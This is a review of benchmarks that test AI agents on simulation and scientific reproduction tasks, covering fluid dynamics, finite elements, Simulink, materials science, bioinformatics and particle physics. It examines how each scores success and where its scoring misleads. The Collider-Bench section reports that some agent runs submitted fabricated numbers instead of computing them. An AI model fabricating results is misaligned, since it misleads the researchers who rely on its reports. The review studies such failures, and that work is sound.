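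Convergence has two meanings that are easy to confuse. A solver usually improves its answer in repeated passes, and it has converged in the first sense when further passes hardly change the answer. The result has converged in the second sense when it stays about the same on a finer mesh. A solver can converge in the first sense on a mesh that is too coarse, so the engineer also has to refine the mesh and check the result.

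Few benchmarks make this second check, but CFDCodeBench does. In this companion to FoamBench, models write their own Python programs for 24 flow problems. Somasekharan and colleagues rerun each program with smaller cells and time steps, and require the error to fall. In 2025, the best model passed all the checks on only 14% of the problems. FoamBench itself does not include this rerun. According to *CFD Forge* (2026), most earlier agents for fluid simulation either treat a run without errors as a success or leave the judgement to a language model or a person.

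A result can also match the reference and still be physically wrong, because the reference is normally another simulation. If a tutorial uses a coarse mesh to run quickly, an agent that reproduces the mesh's errors gets full marks.

### How FoamBench measures the error in a flow field

FoamBench compares the agent's solution with the reference at the final time, using the normalised mean-squared error (NMSE):

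NMSE = 100% × Σ(*y*ᵢ − *ŷ*ᵢ)² / Σ*y*ᵢ²

Here *y*ᵢ is the reference value at point *i* and *ŷ*ᵢ is the agent's value. An NMSE of up to 10% gets a full mark, and one between 10% and 30% gets half a mark. A case counts as a success only if it runs and gets the full mark.

If a flow has four points with reference velocities of 1, 2, 3 and 2 metres per second, the squares of these velocities add up to 18.

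| Solution | Velocities (m/s) | Sum of squared errors | NMSE | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small errors | 1.1, 1.9, 3.2, 2.1 | 0.07 | 0.4% | Full mark |
| 30% too slow everywhere | 0.7, 1.4, 2.1, 1.4 | 1.62 | 9.0% | Full mark |
| Backward flow at the first point | −0.3, 2, 3, 2 | 1.69 | 9.4% | Full mark |

The threshold is more generous than it sounds because NMSE squares the errors. If every velocity is off by the same fraction *e*, the NMSE is *e*², so a limit of 10% allows a uniform error of about 32%, and a limit of 30% allows about 55%. Somasekharan and colleagues defend their limits as common engineering practice, but they treat NMSE and ordinary relative error as interchangeable, when a relative error of 10% corresponds to an NMSE of only 1%.

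Tightening the cutoff from 10% to 1% lowers their best agent's success rate from 33.6% to 26.4%, so about a fifth of its passes depend on the looser limit.

Errors in slow regions add little to the sum, as the last row of the table shows, even though these are sometimes the regions an engineer cares about. For example, reversed flow behind a step affects mixing and heat transfer, but the fast flow above it contributes most of the sum.

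### Cases that run and are still wrong

*A Preliminary Assessment of Coding Agents for CFD Workflows* (2026) lists an obstacle missing from the mesh as an error that can go unnoticed. In the diamond case in FoamBench Advanced, air enters a channel 5 metres high at 1 metre per second, and a diamond blocks 1 metre of the height. The same amount of air has to get through the remaining 4 metres, so its average speed there must be 1.25 metres per second. If the agent leaves out the diamond, the solver computes an empty channel with an average speed of 1 metre per second throughout. The solver reports no error because the calculation is numerically correct for an empty channel.

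Even a comparison with the reference might not catch the mistake. Suppose the real flow has a wake 1 metre wide, moving at half speed from the diamond to the outlet, while the rest of the air moves slightly faster to compensate. If all cells are the same size, the empty channel would have an NMSE of about 5% for velocity, which is low enough to pass. This is a rough estimate, and the smaller cells that the task asks for around the diamond would raise the error by giving the disturbed region more weight.

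A simulation can also have the right form but impossible physics. In *MarkovSim*, Lei, Chen and Zhang (2026) asked a language model for a finite element model of a cube under compression, without giving dimensions or materials. The language model didn't ask for them and wrote a script for a 10-millimetre steel cube compressed by half a millimetre. The published lines of the script treat the steel as purely elastic, which implies a stress of about 10,000 megapascals (the 5% compression multiplied by a stiffness of 200,000 megapascals). Ordinary structural steel yields at around 250 megapascals, so a real cube would deform permanently long before reaching that stress.

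Checks built into the harness can also miss errors. Lei and colleagues' own harness, MarkovSim, builds a model in Abaqus one step at a time and verifies each step before starting the next. They ran it with Claude Sonnet 4.5 three times on each of six standard problems, and 16 of the 18 runs ended within 10% of the published answer. One failed run produced a stress of nearly the right size but the wrong sign, confusing tension with compression. This error passed the harness's checks and a review by a stronger model standing in for the human engineer, and only comparison with the published value revealed it.

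These mistakes were common in the first FoamBench results. The best combination in 2025 was Claude 3.5 Sonnet with Foam-Agent, a multi-agent system designed for OpenFOAM. It got 83.6% of the basic cases to run, but only 33.6% matched the reference closely enough to pass. Of the 92 cases that ran, 55 were too inaccurate.

An agent's files can resemble the reference files and still fail to run, so comparing the two is no substitute for running them. When Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote the basic cases in a single attempt, none of them ran, even though its folder structure scored 0.905 out of 1 for similarity to the reference, the highest of any model tested this way.

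### One number within 10%

*FEABench* scores each of its 15 main problems on one number, such as a temperature at a given point, rather than comparing whole fields. The answer has to be within 10% of the reference. This makes scoring simple and allows for legitimate differences in mesh and method, but an agent can get a single number right by accident.

That seems to have happened in the benchmark's first results, from April 2025. The benchmark paper's own agent, which used Gemini 1.5 Pro, wrote COMSOL commands, 88% of which executed. It got within 10% of the right answer on one problem, where the correct temperature was 18.3 °C and it reported 20 °C. But 20 °C is COMSOL's default temperature, so the agent probably hadn't solved the problem.

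The example also shows that a percentage tolerance makes little sense for temperatures in Celsius, because zero on that scale is arbitrary. The error is 9.3% in Celsius but 0.6% in kelvin. A 10% tolerance in kelvin would accept anything from about −11 °C to 47 °C.

### A general harness against specialised systems

Until recently, most researchers who built simulation agents added separate agents for planning, writing and reviewing, a searchable database of examples, and instructions to reflect on mistakes. In September 2026, Shi and Zhang tested whether these additions are still useful. They gave six sets of tasks to general-purpose coding harnesses and compared the results with those published for the specialised system associated with each set.

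| Benchmark (cases) | What counts as success | Specialised system, as published | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 | Qwen3.5-Plus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FoamBench (110) | Fields match the reference | 97 | 106 | 102 | 98 | 85 |
| MetaOpenFOAM v1 (8) | Runs to convergence | 8 | 8 | 7 | 6 | 4 |
| MetaOpenFOAM v2 (13) | Runs to convergence | 13 | 13 | 13 | 13 | 13 |
| NL2FOAM (21) | Runs to convergence | 21 | 21 | 21 | 21 | 18 |
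| MCP-SIM (12) | Runs to convergence | 11 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| FEABench (15) | One number within 10% | 5 | 5 | 5 | 3 | 3 |

The best general harness equalled or beat the specialised system on every set. On FoamBench it succeeded on 96.4% of cases, against 88.2% for Foam-Agent 2.0. The scoring rule also affects the scores in the table. The best agents have perfect scores on the four sets that only require a run to converge, but reach 33.3% on FEABench, which checks a number. The problems differ too, so the scoring rule doesn't explain the whole gap, but the perfect scores are weak evidence that the results are right.

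Shi and Zhang then changed one thing at a time, using Claude Opus 4.6 throughout. Apart from the chance to repair errors, solver tutorials made the biggest difference on FoamBench. The agent solved 80.9% of the cases without tutorials, 92.7% with a list of tutorials it could choose to open, and 96.4% when it had to read the relevant one first. On 45 tasks from SimBench, required reading raised the score only from 48.9% to 55.6%. Telling the agent to reflect on its files before running the solver left the FoamBench score unchanged at 106 cases.

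The gain from tutorials is hard to attribute to general knowledge of fluid dynamics, because the FoamBench cases are variations on those same tutorials and the requests often omit the geometry. A human expert without the tutorial couldn't know a missing dimension such as the height of a step. Models that succeed without being given the tutorial, which is public, have presumably memorised it.

Shi and Zhang list several limitations. They ran each configuration once, so they can't say how much the scores vary from run to run. Some sets are so small that a difference of one or two cases means nothing, and Shi and Zhang base their quantitative claims on FoamBench alone. They also copied the specialised systems' scores from the original papers instead of rerunning those systems with the same models.

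This last limitation matters because the choice of model can change the score by more than the general harness's 8-point lead. Foam-Agent 2.0 scored 88.2% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a much older model than Claude Opus 4.6. When Yue and colleagues changed only the model, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-4o, the score fell by 29 points to 59.1%.

The comparison also mixes two measures, which Shi and Zhang don't mention. Yue and colleagues describe their 88.2% as an "executable success rate", the share of cases that ran, while the general harness's 96.4% is the share whose fields matched the reference. Somasekharan and colleagues' 33.6% is more comparable, since it is the share of cases in which Foam-Agent, with the same model, matched the reference. The general harness with a 2026 model therefore probably leads by much more than 8 points, but these numbers don't show how much of the lead comes from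 the harness.

The reported scores for FEABench also differ. Shi and Zhang credit the original system with five correct answers out of 15. The *FEABench* paper reports one correct answer, the doubtful 20 °C, for its COMSOL agent and four for a different agent that wrote Python programs instead.

The 110 FoamBench cases also carry less information than 110 unrelated problems would, because they form 11 families of ten. One misunderstanding about a tutorial could make all ten cases in a family fail, which is more than the nine cases that separate 97 from 106.

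Finally, the general harness wasn't entirely general, because some rules in its prompt fit FoamBench very closely. Shi and Zhang acknowledge that the prompt contains engineering judgement, and they published it in full. One rule is that the agent must keep a special region of water depth from the tutorial even if the request is for "uniform" initial conditions, on the grounds that "uniform" refers only to the background. Another is that it must not change the tutorial's mesh just because the mesh looks too coarse, since a different mesh would make the case fail the evaluation. An engineer who doubted a mesh would normally refine it and see whether the answer changed.

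On some configurations, Shi and Zhang found that a judge model's verdict on execution and the numerical check of the fields differed by about 20 points. This is much smaller than the 50-point gap between running and matching in the 2025 results, although the two comparisons used different checks. A 20-point gap is still large enough to change the ranking of systems whose papers define success differently.

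### Testing against requirements

*SimuVerity*, from October 2026, is a benchmark for Simulink, a program in which engineers connect blocks, such as motors, batteries and controllers, and simulate how the whole system behaves over time. Its tasks range from robotics and aerospace to batteries and biomedical systems. Each task gives a written specification, which the agent can satisfy with any design, even one that doesn't resemble a reference model.

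A submission must first pass three checks: the file exists, it runs in Simulink, and it contains the required functions and connections and produces usable output. Submissions that pass then face about six hidden tests per task, which vary the load, introduce disturbances or faults, and examine start-up and recovery. Programs written for each task convert the measurements into scores on up to six dimensions.

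One task asks for an electric axle that drives a vehicle and recovers energy when braking. These were the scores of one model built by Claude Opus 4.8:

| Dimension | What the tests measure in this task | Weight | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | How closely the torque follows the requested torque | 0.25 | 100.00 |
| Output quality | Torque ripple, balance of the currents, smoothness of the ride | 0.10 | 100.00 |
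| Mechanistic fidelity | Whether the electrical and mechanical parts affect each other as they should | 0.25 | 78.25 |
| Control and causal integrity | Whether pressing the pedals causes the right changes in torque and speed | 0.20 | 71.88 |
| Robustness | How much performance is lost under other operating conditions | 0.10 | 99.90 |
| Dynamic response | Delays in starting and braking | 0.10 | 100.00 |

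The total is a weighted geometric mean, which multiplies together each score raised to the power of its weight. Here it is 88.03, slightly below the ordinary weighted average of 88.9. The difference grows when one score is very low. If the control score had been 10, the geometric mean would have been about 59 and the ordinary average about 77. A zero on any dimension with a positive weight makes the total zero. This suits engineering, since accurate torque doesn't make up for brakes that don't respond.

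Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code had the best overall score, 42.86, averaged over three runs of every task. GPT-5.5 in Codex scored 41.72, which is too close to say which is better. Both models date from spring 2026, and newer ones may do better. The reference systems scored 96.01 on the same tests, so the requirements are achievable.

Of Claude Opus 4.8's submissions, 86.5% ran and 76.9% passed all three gates. Those that passed averaged about 56 points. Overall, the agent lost about 57 of 100 points, 23 because submissions failed a gate and 34 because its working models didn't perform well enough. A benchmark that checked only whether submissions ran would have missed most of these losses.

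Resemblance to the reference system was a poor guide to a model's quality. Experts sorted 95 of the models that Claude Opus 4.8 built according to how closely their structure followed the reference. Seven of the 39 closest matches scored zero, including a radar model that gave wrong distances and speeds for its targets. Two models whose designs differed greatly from the reference scored 85.10 and 80.07.

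The automatic scores also agree well with the judgement of two experts, who rated 30 of the models without seeing the scores. The rank correlation between the experts' average ratings and the scores was 0.94. All 30 came from a single run of one agent, so the agreement may be weaker for other agents' designs.

The benchmark is limited because experts derived its requirements largely from the behaviour of the reference systems rather than from measurements of real machines. Its scores also leave out readability. Of the 31 models that scored at least 70 in one run, the experts judged eight to have severely disordered diagrams, which would make the models hard for a colleague to check or modify.

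### Do these tasks represent industrial work?

Shi and Zhang object to the benchmarks they used, including FoamBench, because a one-line request derived from a tutorial skips much of what engineers do: consulting manuals, looking for comparable cases, and adjusting the model as intermediate results come in. If they are right, a score of 96.4% is little evidence of how well an agent would handle industrial simulation.

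The evidence mostly supports them, though much of it concerns weaker models. Foam-Agent with Claude 3.5 Sonnet matched the reference on only four of the 16 advanced FoamBench cases (25%). *PhyNiKCE* (2026) puts the accuracy of earlier agents at about 30% on complex cases from the research literature. *A Preliminary Assessment of Coding Agents for CFD Workflows* concludes that agents are promising for simple two-dimensional problems, but that three-dimensional and industrial problems need much more work. Shi and Zhang didn't run the advanced FoamBench cases, so their study can't show how much of this difficulty remains for newer models.

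A more recent paper, *Does a completed simulation run mean a usable urban wind result* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), tests agents on simulations of wind around buildings. Half of the 30 evaluated tasks require two or three linked simulations. In one, the agent has to determine how surface roughness affects the wind by running three cases that differ only in roughness. If it also changes the wind speed in one case, the comparison no longer isolates the effect of roughness, even though all three cases run.

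Qu and colleagues award up to 60 points for complete, traceable files and up to 40 for numbers that their scorer can recompute from the raw output or check against a reference. In November 2026, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash in a basic harness scored at least 60 on 28 of the 30 tasks but earned points for its numbers on only six. Nearly all of its average score of 62.5 out of 100 came from the files.

They then gave the same model a harness called WindPilot, which compares the agent's settings and results with the task's requirements while it works and reports where they differ. The number of tasks with numerical credit rose from six to 17. This qualifies the conclusion of Shi and Zhang, who found that specialised machinery adds little. Shi and Zhang had tested an instruction to reflect, which leaves the model to find its own mistakes, whereas WindPilot uses ordinary programs to recompute the numbers.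 Each configuration ran only once per task, and the model is a low-cost one. The reference results also come from OpenFOAM simulations, so matching them doesn't prove that the wind would behave that way in a real street.

Shi and Zhang propose three changes to future benchmarks. The first is to report execution, benchmark success and physical validity separately. This would have prevented the confusion over Foam-Agent's 88.2%, and it takes little extra work when the scorer already checks both execution and accuracy. Checking physical validity takes more work because it requires comparison with experiments or well-established solutions.

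Their second proposal is to give agents manuals, tutorials and community examples, and to test whether they find and use the right ones. This is closer to normal practice than withholding the documents, but only if the answer isn't a lightly edited copy of one of the documents. Agents can also rely on them too much. In some of the failures that Shi and Zhang observed, the agent copied every setting from a tutorial and missed a boundary condition that the request implied.

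The third is to change the requirements during the task, for example by asking for a different turbulence model or a finer mesh. MarkovSim's results suggest that this kind of exchange matters. The stand-in for the human engineer reviewed the work 134 times over the 18 runs and asked for 27 corrections. All 27 concerned the engineer's intent, such as the direction of a load, rather than the software. A one-line task with no one to consult doesn't test whether an agent notices that it has misunderstood the request.

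A changing task needs a new reference solution after every change and a scorer that can compare results on different meshes. The FoamBench evaluation that Shi and Zhang used can't compare results across meshes, so it would fail an agent for refining the mesh, which their proposed task would require.

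## Turning real studies into test cases

Each FoamBench request comes from a tutorial whose author had already decided what to simulate and how. Designers who want tasks closer to research start from real scientific studies, but these need adapting before they can serve as tests. A study's data may be very large, its methods section usually omits some settings, and its conclusion may be hard to score. How the designers handle these problems determines how much of the original work the agent still has to do.

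The first benchmarks of this kind cut studies into short questions. DiscoveryBench, which Majumder and colleagues released in 2024, has 264 tasks from published papers in six fields. The agent gets a dataset and a question, and answers with a hypothesis, for example about how two variables are related. BixBench followed in 2025 with nearly 300 questions about some 50 biological analyses. The best models at the time answered about 17% correctly, but the strongest current models solve most of them. Its successor, BixBench3, requires 138 files from 20 studies, and Koch and colleagues consider each step within a task comparable to a whole BixBench problem. An attempt at one task took 6.8 hours and cost $43 on average.

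### Choosing a study

Designers reject most of the literature before they write any tasks. For *CompMat-Bench*, Zhang, Felix and colleagues (2026) started with 1,912 articles that four journals published between January and March 2026. They were looking for studies in computational materials science, in which researchers calculate a material's properties from the physics of its atoms and electrons. They kept studies with a checkable result that they had the resources to reproduce, and dropped any that had been public before August 2025, because a model might have seen them in training. This left 72 studies, from which they picked 14 by hand. They then added a fifteenth that had served as a pilot.

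Koch and colleagues required public raw data, at least four published result files, and an analysis that would finish within 24 hours on 32 processors. Sixteen of their 20 tasks involve transcriptomics (the measurement of gene activity). Drug discovery is over-represented among the tasks compared with a random sample of recent biology papers.

Tasks based on real studies use questions that mattered to somebody and data with problems that no test designer planted. But the criteria for selecting studies favour those that are cheap, tidy and well documented. Most published studies also succeeded, so an agent rarely gets a dataset from which the original researchers learned nothing.

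Terminal-Bench-Science bases its tasks on scientists' own workflows. These can include routine work that nobody would publish, such as calibrating a sensor, but the benchmark's coverage depends on who volunteers. Terminal-Bench lists 19 tasks from the life sciences, 17 each from the physical and mathematical sciences, nine from engineering and eight from the Earth sciences. Only one task concerns the atmosphere and climate.

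### Cutting out a question

Many simulations in materials science run for hours or days, and a benchmark that includes them has to rerun them for every attempt by every agent. AutoMat, an earlier materials benchmark, allows each run up to 96 processor cores for 72 hours, or almost 7,000 core-hours. Other designers leave out heavy computation, which restricts their tests to work that needs little computing time.

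Zhang and colleagues ran each computationally demanding simulation once, in advance, and made separate tasks from the setup and the analysis. In the setup tasks, the agent writes the input files and a program checks the settings without running the simulation. In the analysis tasks, the agent works from the saved output. In a third kind of task, the calculations are light enough for the agent to run itself.

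To find suitable steps, they had a language model break each paper into calculations that each produce a new quantity, then checked the breakdown against the paper. One study concerns chromium nitride, a magnetic material. The first step uses quantum mechanics to model the material's electrons, the second derives how strongly the magnetism of neighbouring atoms interacts, and the third computes the energies of spin waves, which are ripples in the magnetisation. An agent given the third task receives the finished results of the first two.

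This saves a lot of computing. A typical model uses about 75 core-hours on all 94 tasks, or roughly 0.8 per task. Zhang and colleagues also built eight workflows in which the agent runs every stage itself, and 24 runs of these take about 3,300 core-hours, or roughly 138 per run.

An agent that can't run its input files never sees an error message. GPT-5.6 Sol passed 77% of the input tasks and about 97% of the others. In one input task, about two stacked atom-thin layers, one line must name an element for each of six atom types. The manual's example has two names, and all four agents that Zhang and colleagues examined closely wrote two, as did the agents in all 15 repeat runs. A researcher would probably have run the file, read the error and fixed it within minutes, so this failure comes partly from how the designers divided the study into tasks.

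Running the software wouldn't have exposed every mistake. In another task on the same material, all four agents left out the correction for the weak attraction that holds the two layers together. The software can finish without that correction and give a poor answer.

### How much of the method to specify

BixBench3 always prescribes the method, so its scores can't show how much agents depend on that help. In CompMat-Bench, Zhang and colleagues varied the amount of guidance while keeping the target and the scoring the same. For the spin-wave task, for instance, the full prompt names the two mathematical steps that lead to the energies, and the reduced prompt leaves them out.

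With full guidance on single tasks, nine models passed between 62.8% and 97.9% of the 94 tasks. GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November 2026, had the top score with 92 tasks. Only 52 tasks have a reduced prompt that differs from the full one, so the single-task columns here cover those 52:

| Model | Single task, full guidance | Single task, reduced guidance | Workflow, full guidance | Workflow, reduced guidance |
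|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 96% | 94% | 100% | 88% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 88% | 88% | 92% | 75% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 90% | 83% | 79% | 54% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 63% | 54% | 42% | 50% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 62% | 60% | 54% | 33% |

The two strongest models here did much worse when tasks were longer and guidance was reduced, but not when only one of these changed. Gemini 3.8 Flash lost 11 points with longer tasks, 7 with reduced guidance and 36 with both. A likely reason is that agents are told what to do next in a guided workflow and have only one step to work out in an unguided single task. In an unguided workflow, they have to plan the whole calculation. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash lost 21 points from longer tasks alone, and 11 of its 26 failed workflow runs hit the five-hour limit.

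Each workflow figure is based on 24 runs, so one run changes it by about four percentage points, and DeepSeek's apparent improvement with less guidance is a difference of only two runs. For 18 of the 52 tasks, the reduced prompt omits only explanations or hints, so these results may understate the effect of withholding a method entirely.

The seven models ranked in almost the same order on the cheap single tasks as on the workflows, with a rank correlation of 0.93 under full guidance and 0.92 under reduced guidance. But single-task scores are a poor guide to the success rate on workflows. Gemini 3.8 Flash passed 90% of guided steps but failed almost half of the unguided workflows, which are closer to what a scientist would give it.

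The workflows also show that agents can carry on despite warning signs, a weakness that short tasks can hide. In the chromium nitride workflow, nine of the 15 failing runs used unsuitable settings for an intermediate step that describes the electrons as localised orbitals. Either the calculation didn't converge or the orbitals' spread was 105 to 215 square ångströms, compared with 25 to 28 in the passing runs. The software printed these signs in its output, but the agents went on to the next stage. Zhang and colleagues suggest that researchers learn to spot such oddities through practice and rarely write them down, so models have little text to learn from.

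### Establishing the reference answer

The simplest reference is whatever the original authors published. BixBench3 does this, and its scorer needs a way to decide how close is close enough. For a table of gene activity, it multiplies three numbers: a score for having the right rows, a score for having the right columns, and Lin's concordance correlation coefficient (CCC) for the values. The formula for the last is:

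CCC = 2 cov(*x*, *y*) / [var(*x*) + var(*y*) + (mean(*x*) − mean(*y*))²]

Here *x* stands for the published values and *y* for the agent's. If the published values are 1, 2 and 3 and the agent's are 2, 4 and 6, the ordinary correlation is a perfect 1, but the CCC is only 0.36. An agent that scaled its data differently could get this result even if its biological conclusions matched the published ones, so the prompt has to specify the method.

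A file passes if the product is at least 0.80. An agent with 0.95 for rows, 1.00 for columns and a CCC of 0.84 would score 0.798 and just fail. To set the threshold, Koch and colleagues asked experts to rate 25 files from 1 to 5, where 4 or more meant that the differences didn't change the main interpretation. They then used the average score of the files rated 4 or more. Unless those files all scored exactly 0.80, some scored lower, so the benchmark would fail files that experts had accepted. The published scores may therefore be somewhat too low.

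Their results also don't fully fit the idea that agents fail because errors build up along a chain of analysis. Averaged over models, 30% of the files made directly from raw data passed, compared with 44% of those one step further on and 24% of those beyond that. The first step was harder than the second, perhaps because it involves the largest files or because the second-step files come from easier studies. Tasks with more than 100 gigabytes of raw data scored only 0.10 on average.

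Zhang and colleagues instead used their own reproduction of each study as the reference. The reproduced values sometimes differ from the published ones, mostly because the papers don't report every input and the team had to choose the missing ones. Rerunning a study ensures that the reference fits the inputs the agent gets, but it also makes the reference depend on the team's choices.

The scorer accepts ranges and physically equivalent answers to avoid penalising other good choices. For example, a calculation becomes more accurate as a setting called the plane-wave cutoff rises, so the scorer requires only a minimum value. A crystal that the agent has shifted sideways still counts as the same crystal. The usual tolerance for computed quantities is 10%, so for a spin-wave splitting of 6.13 millielectronvolts, anything from about 5.51 to 6.74 passes. A task typically has about 12 such checks,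 and the agent must pass them all.

### Checking that someone can solve it

We can't learn anything about an agent from its failure on a task if nobody can get from the inputs to the reference answer. Koch and colleagues list six stages in the construction of BixBench3, but none involves regenerating all 138 files from the raw data, so the highest achievable score may be below 1. The designers of a particle-physics benchmark had to check more directly whether the reference answers could be reached, because they knew the published information was incomplete.

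*Collider-Bench* (Faroughy, Pang and colleagues, 2026) uses searches for new particles at the Large Hadron Collider. In such a search, physicists count collisions that have an unusual combination of products and compare the count with what known physics predicts. To interpret the result, they also need to know how many collisions a hypothetical particle would add. Outsiders can estimate this by simulating the particle and applying the search paper's selection rules, but without the experiment's internal software they must rely on public approximations.

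The agent receives the paper, the hypothetical particle and a set of bins, and submits the expected number of collisions in each bin. All ten tasks come from four searches by one experiment, CMS. Faroughy and colleagues excluded searches that depend too heavily on internal software, which makes the tasks fair but leaves out the searches that are hardest to reproduce.

The scorer measures an agent's error, *d*, as the square root of FoamBench's normalised mean-squared error, with counts per bin in place of flow values. A physicist working with Claude Opus 4.7 solved every task first, and Faroughy and colleagues set the pass mark at 0.33, the physicist's worst result on any task. This is about as lenient as FoamBench's limit for a full mark.

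In May 2026, no agent working alone reliably matched the physicist, and even the strongest passed only some of the tasks. The pass mark favours the physicist because it was based on the physicist's own results. Still, Claude Opus 4.7 was also tested alone, so the gap gives some idea of what expert supervision added.

Agents were much better at the shape of the distribution than at its overall size. The expected number of collisions is roughly the rate at which the particle appears, times the amount of data collected, times the fraction of collisions that pass the selection. If an agent looks up the rate for a particle of the wrong mass and gets a value 50% too high, every bin is also 50% too high. The attempt then fails with a *d* of 0.5, even though the shape is correct.

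Time limits also caused some failures. In one run, Claude Opus 4.7 found that the simulated detector was registering an invisible particle as visible and corrected the error. A physicist could have waited for the new simulation to finish, but it ran past the agent's 2.5-hour limit, so the agent submitted numbers from the faulty one.

Agents may find the published counts in the paper or elsewhere, so a judge model also inspects each run to check where its numbers came from. It classified 87% of 364 runs as genuine attempts, 6% as having no valid result and 6% as fabricated. Most of the fabrications came from a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5.

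### Partial and full reproduction

Wu, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *PaperBenchX*, tested their tasks more thoroughly before release. The benchmark has 93 tasks from 93 papers, in fields from antenna design to robotics. For each task, an expert chose a claim, built the software environment, wrote a reference solution and ran it. The expert then turned the required evidence into a rubric, reran the solution in a clean copy of the environment, and scored good, partly good and invalid solutions to see whether the rubric could distinguish them. Two other experts reviewed the result. This took about ten hours per task, and more than 1,000 hours in all.

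The agent gets the paper, including the result it has to reproduce. To stop it from copying the number, the evaluators delete all its output and rerun its submission, and only the output of this rerun can earn points. The task score is a weighted average of the rubric items, and a task counts as fully reproduced if it scores above 90%.

GPT-6 Astra had the best results in autumn 2026. Its average score was 59.08%, but it fully reproduced only 13 of the 93 tasks (13.98%). On 71 of the 93, none of the ten agents achieved a full reproduction.

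The agents usually built a reasonable model and got it to run, then failed to show that it supported the paper's claim. GPT-6 Astra earned 73% of the points for modelling, 69% for execution and 53% for validation, which covers processing the output and checking it against the claim. In a task about a device that passes light into an optical chip, it earned all the execution points but only 41.9% of the validation points.

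The scoring rule also widens the gap between 59% and 14%. Based on the published averages, validation appears to make up about two-thirds of the total score. If so, an agent with full marks for modelling and execution would still need more than 85% on validation to pass the 90% threshold. Of the 304 attempts that earned at least 80% for both modelling and execution, only 53 counted as full reproductions.

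Which number matters depends on the use. A submission that scores 60% may help a researcher who wants a head start on reproducing a paper, but one who wants to rely on the reproduced result needs a complete submission. Average scores also varied by field, from 34% for radio-frequency filters to 84% for computational materials science. The high score in materials science fits the high pass rates on CompMat-Bench.

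### Discarding what is too easy

Designers may reject a working task because current models can solve it. For Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1, reviewers approved 464 of 920 proposals, contributors submitted 386 finished or draft tasks, and the team kept 70. Specialists checked the science, technical reviewers checked the scoring, and a final reviewer checked overall quality. According to Terminal-Bench, the team calibrated the difficulty of this release against Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

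Claude Opus 5's 30.0% is equivalent to solving 21 of the 70 tasks, but we can infer very little from it about how the model would do on all 464 approved proposals. Its share would be 89% if it could solve all of the other 394 and 5% if it could solve none of them. The true share is somewhere between, because reviewers also rejected tasks for being vague or unrealistic, and the announcement doesn't give a count for each reason. The proposals aren't a cross-section of science either, since the team invites workflows that agents "should be able to do but cannot yet".

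The filter can also lower the scores of the models used in it. If a model solves half of 100 draft tasks 90% of the time and the other half 20% of the time, it averages 55%. The designers run it once on each task and discard the tasks it solves. On average, five of the easier tasks and 40 of the harder ones remain, and the model's expected score on these 45 is 28%. A second model that also averages 55%, but whose successes are unrelated to the first model's, would be expected to score 55% on the same 45 tasks and would look about twice as good. Real models tend to fail on the same tasks, so the actual effect should be smaller.

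On the later Snorkel AI leaderboard for the same 70 tasks, GPT-6 Astra scored 68.1%, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 63.3% and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 40%. GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 22.4%, about 46 points below GPT-6 Astra. Filtering the tasks by difficulty may explain part of that gap. On PaperBenchX, which Wu and colleagues don't describe as filtered by difficulty, GPT-6 Astra leads GPT-5.6 Sol by only four points, both in the average score and in full reproductions. But the two benchmarks test different skills, and contributors developed the Terminal-Bench-Science tasks in public, where newer models could have encountered them in training. We can't tell from this comparison how much each cause contributed to the 46-point gap.

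A difficulty filter helps compare strong models. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, the general version of the test, Claude Fable 5 scored 83.8% and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 78.9%. On the harder version 3.0, they scored 33.8% and 21.1%, so the gap between them grew from 4.9 points to 12.7. Fable 5 scored 50 points lower on version 3.0 because the tasks were harder. The Terminal-Bench-Science team also plans to retire tasks that agents have mastered and calibrate each new release against stronger models, so a lower top score on version 0.2 wouldn't mean that agents had become worse at science.

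CompMat-Bench didn't select tasks by whether models failed them, and the best models now pass nearly all of them, which leaves little room to tell those models apart. The 97.9% score doesn't measure how much of materials science an agent can do, because Zhang and colleagues left out studies whose contribution is a new idea and chose steps with checkable results.

### Real data and generated data

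Real data come with confounders (hidden factors that create misleading associations), missing records and equipment faults that nobody designed. But competent analysts may dispute the reference answer, whether it comes from the original study or from a rerun of its method. *BioAgent Bench* (2026) points out that reasonable choices about how to clean and model biological data can lead to conflicting conclusions, so its designers chose tasks that resemble software engineering more than open-ended data analysis.

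Li and Ho (2026) argue in *GeneBench-Pro* that the problem grows with the length of an analysis. Suppose that at each of six decisions, a competent analyst has an 85% chance of making the same choice as the reference analysis, and that the other choices are equally defensible but change the answer. Only 38% (0.85⁶) of competent analysts would then reach the reference answer, even though none made a mistake. Such a benchmark would look difficult for reasons unrelated to ability.

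Li and Ho, who work at OpenAI, therefore generated the data for all 129 of their problems, which come mostly from genetics and medicine. For each problem, they wrote a program that simulates the whole process behind the data, including its faults. Each problem involves three to 13 decisions that could send an analysis wrong, with a median of six. The agent gets the files, a short description and a precisely defined quantity to estimate, and passes if its estimate is within a set tolerance.

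Li and Ho use the answer that the best analysis can recover from the files as the reference answer, which can differ from the number the designers put into the simulator. If a program simulates 100 tosses of a fair coin and gets 53 heads, a correct analysis of the data gives 0.53. An agent that reports 0.53 therefore doesn't fail because of chance variation in the data.

One problem involves screening for carriers of an invented genetic disease, which affects a child only if both parents carry the faulty gene. The agent has to estimate the risk that remains for a couple when one partner, who has African ancestry, has tested negative. If *c* is the share of people who are carriers and *s* is the test's sensitivity (the share of carriers it detects), then, ignoring false positives, the chance that someone with a negative result is a carrier is

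*c*(1 − *s*) / [*c*(1 − *s*) + (1 − *c*)]

For example, with *c* = 0.20 and *s* = 0.90, the remaining risk is 2.4%, and with *s* = 0.80 it is 4.8%. The test in the problem is worse at detecting one type of mutation in people of African ancestry, so an agent that uses a single sensitivity for everybody gets the wrong risk. The agent must also ignore signals that only look like the mutation, and average over all potential partners instead of only those who took the test. The correct remaining risk is 3.96%. The final answer, 0.277%, is this risk multiplied by the partners' carrier rate of about 28% and by the one-in-four chance that a child of two carriers is affected.

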